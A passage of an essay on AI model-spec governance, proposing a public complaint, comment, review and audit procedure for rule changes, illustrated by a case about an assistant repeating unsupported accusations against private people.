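| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Clearer wording, including on political content | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's experiment, 2023 | Anthropic and its partner, though participants added statements | About 1,000 Americans | An experimental model, later one principle for Claude 3 | Anthropic |
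| Anthropic's constitution, 2026 | Anthropic | Staff, chosen experts and Claude models | The whole document | Anthropic |
| Meta's forum, 2023 | Meta and Stanford | 1,545 people in four countries | No clearly traceable rule | Meta |

The company could overrule the public in every case. Facebook once made a stronger commitment by letting users vote, from 2009, on changes to its governing documents. The result was binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted on a package of changes that included ending the votes. About 88% opposed it, but Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result required about 300 million voters. Facebook treated the result as advisory and ended the votes.

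A lower threshold would have made the votes effective, but it would have let less than a tenth of a percent of users decide for everyone else, and non-users had no vote. Surveys and public comments avoid this problem if the developer uses them for different purposes. A random sample shows what a broad group of people prefers, and an open comment period can gather facts the drafters missed from the few people who know them.

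### A procedure for important changes

The procedure below combines these methods. It would apply to changes that could seriously harm someone, weaken an existing protection, or take away something that many people rely on. Correcting a rule's grammar would require only an entry in a public list of changes. The deadlines are examples, counted from the day the developer registers a complaint.

| Step | Deadline | What the developer does |
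|---|---|---|
| Intake | Day 3 | Confirms receipt, whether or not the person has an account |
| Triage | Day 7 | Ranks the complaint by severity |
| Evidence check | Day 35 | Tests how often the problem occurs and whom it affects |
| Proposal | Day 45 | Publishes old and new wording, reasons, alternatives and difficult examples |
| Comment | Days 45–75 | Accepts comments from anyone and surveys a random sample |
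| Decision | Day 100 | Publishes the final rule and answers the main arguments |
| Staged release | Days 100–130 | Tests the change on a small share of conversations before extending it |
| Outside review | Requests by day 130, ruling by day 160 | Gives an independent reviewer its evidence and reasons |
| Audit | Day 310 | Pays for outsiders to check whether the change worked |

The developer would still write the rule. The outside reviewer could send a decision back if the developer ignored serious evidence, gave no relevant reason or skipped a step. It could also suspend a change that was likely to cause serious harm before the review was finished. The example of the bodies that hear appeals under European law suggests two safeguards. The developer shouldn't be able to choose a different reviewer for each case, and it should commit in advance to following the reviewer's rulings.

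### Accusations against private people

Suppose a developer's policy lets its assistant repeat an accusation against a named private person if a newspaper has published it. Over three months, 40 people object. Twelve of them are people the assistant has repeated accusations against, and five of those have no account. The developer accepts their complaints anyway, along with a screenshot that one man's sister received from a neighbor.

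Staff rank the complaints by how badly the worst-affected person could suffer and whether anyone could repair the damage, so a false accusation of child abuse goes to the top even if only one person reports it. Three journalists complain that the assistant is already too cautious about court cases, and their complaints go to the same team because any new rule will affect journalists too.

The team then grades a random sample of 5,000 answers about named private people. In 15 of them, or 0.3%, the assistant makes an accusation that no cited or available source supports. If the assistant gives 2 million such answers a month, that implies about 6,000 unsupported accusations a month, with a plausible range of 3,400 to 9,900. The team finds that many of the unsupported accusations come from confusing two people with the same name, a problem that none of the 40 complaints mentioned.

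The existing policy may not settle what to do. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Spec, for example, the assistant was not supposed to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online. Whether information counted as private depended partly on context, so a user could have a mayor's office number but not her personal one. A rule like that gives little guidance on whether it is still fair to repeat an eight-year-old newspaper report about a plumber's arrest.

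On day 45, the developer proposes new wording. Under it, the assistant could report a charge, lawsuit or official investigation only if it cites a source that clearly identifies the person, and it would have to include the outcome if one is available. It could not imply guilt before a conviction. The developer also publishes two alternatives, keeping the old rule or banning all accusations without a conviction, and explains why it prefers its proposal to both.

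Good examples help readers interpret a rule the same way. OpenAI says that one reader of a rule should be able to write an answer to a realistic request that another reader recognizes as clearly following or breaking the rule. The developer could test its draft on requests about a village mayor accused of taking bribes, a man whom a court acquitted ten years ago, and a landlord whom several tenants have sued. If its own staff give different answers, the rule isn't ready to publish.

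During the comment period, a company that sells background checks organizes 30,000 identical letters against the change, all making the single argument that landlords will face more risk. A domestic violence helpline sends one letter, pointing out that a woman who asks for help writing a statement about her former partner would probably have no court document to cite, so the assistant might refuse to help her. This is a serious fault that the drafters missed.

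The developer exempts people who want help describing their own experiences, although the assistant still can't present their account to someone else as an established fact. It tells the company that landlords can still learn about documented court cases, and that a tenant can lose a home over a false accusation. The developer can use the survey when balancing caution and openness, but it doesn't let a majority remove protection against invented crimes.

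Before releasing the change, the developer decides to stop the release if the new version isn't clearly better at avoiding unsupported accusations or if it refuses more than 4% of questions about well-documented cases. In a new sample of 5,000 answers, unsupported accusations fall from 15 to 4, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the assistant refuses 70 of 1,000 questions about well-documented cases, up from 20. The developer pauses the release and trains the model on better examples, which reduces refusals to 35.

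Newspaper publishers then ask for an outside review because, in practice, the assistant accepts national papers as sources but often rejects local ones. The reviewer finds no explanation for this in the decision and gives the developer 30 days to explain the practice or change it, but doesn't write a list of acceptable newspapers.

Six months after the full release, outside auditors repeat the tests and look for new problems, such as people with common names having trouble finding their own public records. They should also test whether the model follows the written rule. *SpecEval (2025)* audited 16 models from six developers and found that even the highest-scoring model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84% for following its developer's constitution. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI has since released its own tests for the Model Spec, which could help outside auditors, but an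 audit also needs questions that the developer hasn't seen.

### Emergencies

At 6,000 unsupported accusations a month, waiting until day 130 would allow about 26,000 more. The developer should therefore be able to act before consulting anyone. On day 2, it could add a filter against unsourced accusations of violent or sexual crimes. Within a week, it would publish what the filter does, why it couldn't wait, and whether a government asked for it.

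The filter would expire after 45 days unless a senior employee other than the one who ordered it renewed it and gave reasons. It could be renewed at most twice, which would keep it in place until day 137 at the latest, just long enough for the ordinary procedure to produce a permanent rule. If lifting the filter would put people in danger, the outside reviewer could grant one further extension. The same emergency procedure should be available when a restriction causes the emergency, for example if a new filter makes the assistant refuse to explain how to treat an overdose.

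The experience of US agencies suggests why an expiry date is necessary. Agencies can skip the usual notice before issuing a rule if they have good cause, and they often ask for comments afterwards instead. In 2012, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined a sample of major rules issued without a proposal. Agencies had asked for comments on 77 of them, but for 26 of those they neither responded to the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. An agency has little reason to revisit a rule already in force, and an AI developer would have no more reason to revisit a filter.

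### Delay, capture, secrecy and the freedom to differ

The schedule above takes just over four months, which may seem too slow for how fast AI changes, but most updates to an assistant wouldn't need it. US rulemaking can take much longer. In a 2009 study of 16 rules, the Government Accountability Office found that they took about four years on average. Since OpenAI usually writes its Spec for up to three months ahead, it could often publish a planned change for a month of comment without delaying the training. Some harm will still happen during the wait, and some developers will avoid the wait by labelling every change an emergency. The reviewer could discourage this by publishing how often each developer uses the emergency route.

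Organized groups are a more serious problem, because they can dominate a procedure without cheating. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on US rules and found that business commenters influenced the final rules while other commenters did not. Much of the influence also comes before the regulator publishes a proposal. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters (2011) examined rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry had far more contact with the regulator during this period than environmental groups did.

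An AI developer's largest customers would have the same advantage. The developer should publish a record of meetings about a planned rule, including meetings before the proposal, and pay some of the costs of small groups that represent third parties. A lobby can't easily pack a random sample of the public, but the company can still influence the answers through the questions it writes. Letting participants add questions, as Anthropic did with statements in 2023, reduces that influence.

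Secrecy is sometimes justified. If a developer published exactly how it detects requests for help with biological weapons, people could use the description to avoid detection. But it can publish what the assistant refuses to do without publishing how the filter works. OpenAI already says that its public Spec may leave out some details but is fully consistent with the intended behavior. An outside reviewer with the right clearance could check the confidential part and set a date for reconsidering its secrecy. In the example of private people, the developer might have to withhold the names in its filter, since a public list would draw attention to the accusations it was trying to stop.

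A common procedure needn't make every assistant the same, though developers may also fear that it would. One developer could have its assistant report charges from any reputable newspaper, and another could accept only court records, as long as both considered the people affected and gave relevant reasons. A company founded to make a blunt or religious assistant could keep that character. The procedure would limit the company's freedom mainly where its choices harm people who never chose its product. A small developer would have a better objection in the cost. It might share a reviewer with other developers and run shorter surveys, but it should still accept complaints from non-users.

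### Letting each person choose

Personal settings, like the ones OpenAI added for warmth, can avoid many of these disputes without a public vote. OpenAI acknowledged in its survey report that no single default will suit everyone, and said it might offer several. Giving people a choice is often better than a compromise that nobody likes, but most people never change a default, so someone still has to choose it fairly.

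Settings can also have limits. In its October 2025 Spec, OpenAI allowed customization to override only "guideline"-level rules, which cover matters such as style. Users could change some stronger defaults, such as objectivity, with an explicit instruction. Neither users nor businesses could switch off the rule on other people's privacy, which was at the highest level, "root."

Suppose the developer offered a setting called "show unverified accusations." A curious neighbor could turn it on, but the contractor he asked about would bear the consequences. Even if the contractor had an account and turned the setting off there, the neighbor would still see the accusations.

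Even a setting that few people use could leave most of the harm in place. Suppose 10% of users turn it on, but they ask 60% of the questions about private people because they are the most interested in other people's affairs. If the restriction prevented every unsupported accusation for everyone else, the total would fall by only 40%, from 6,000 a month to 3,600.

The developer could instead let third parties opt out of being discussed by the assistant. That could work well for images of people, since few strangers have a good reason to need one. For accusations, an opt-out would help a dishonest contractor hide his convictions as easily as it would protect an innocent one, and it might stop the assistant from discussing anyone else with the same name. The developer would have to verify each person's identity and would need a rule for deciding which requests to refuse.
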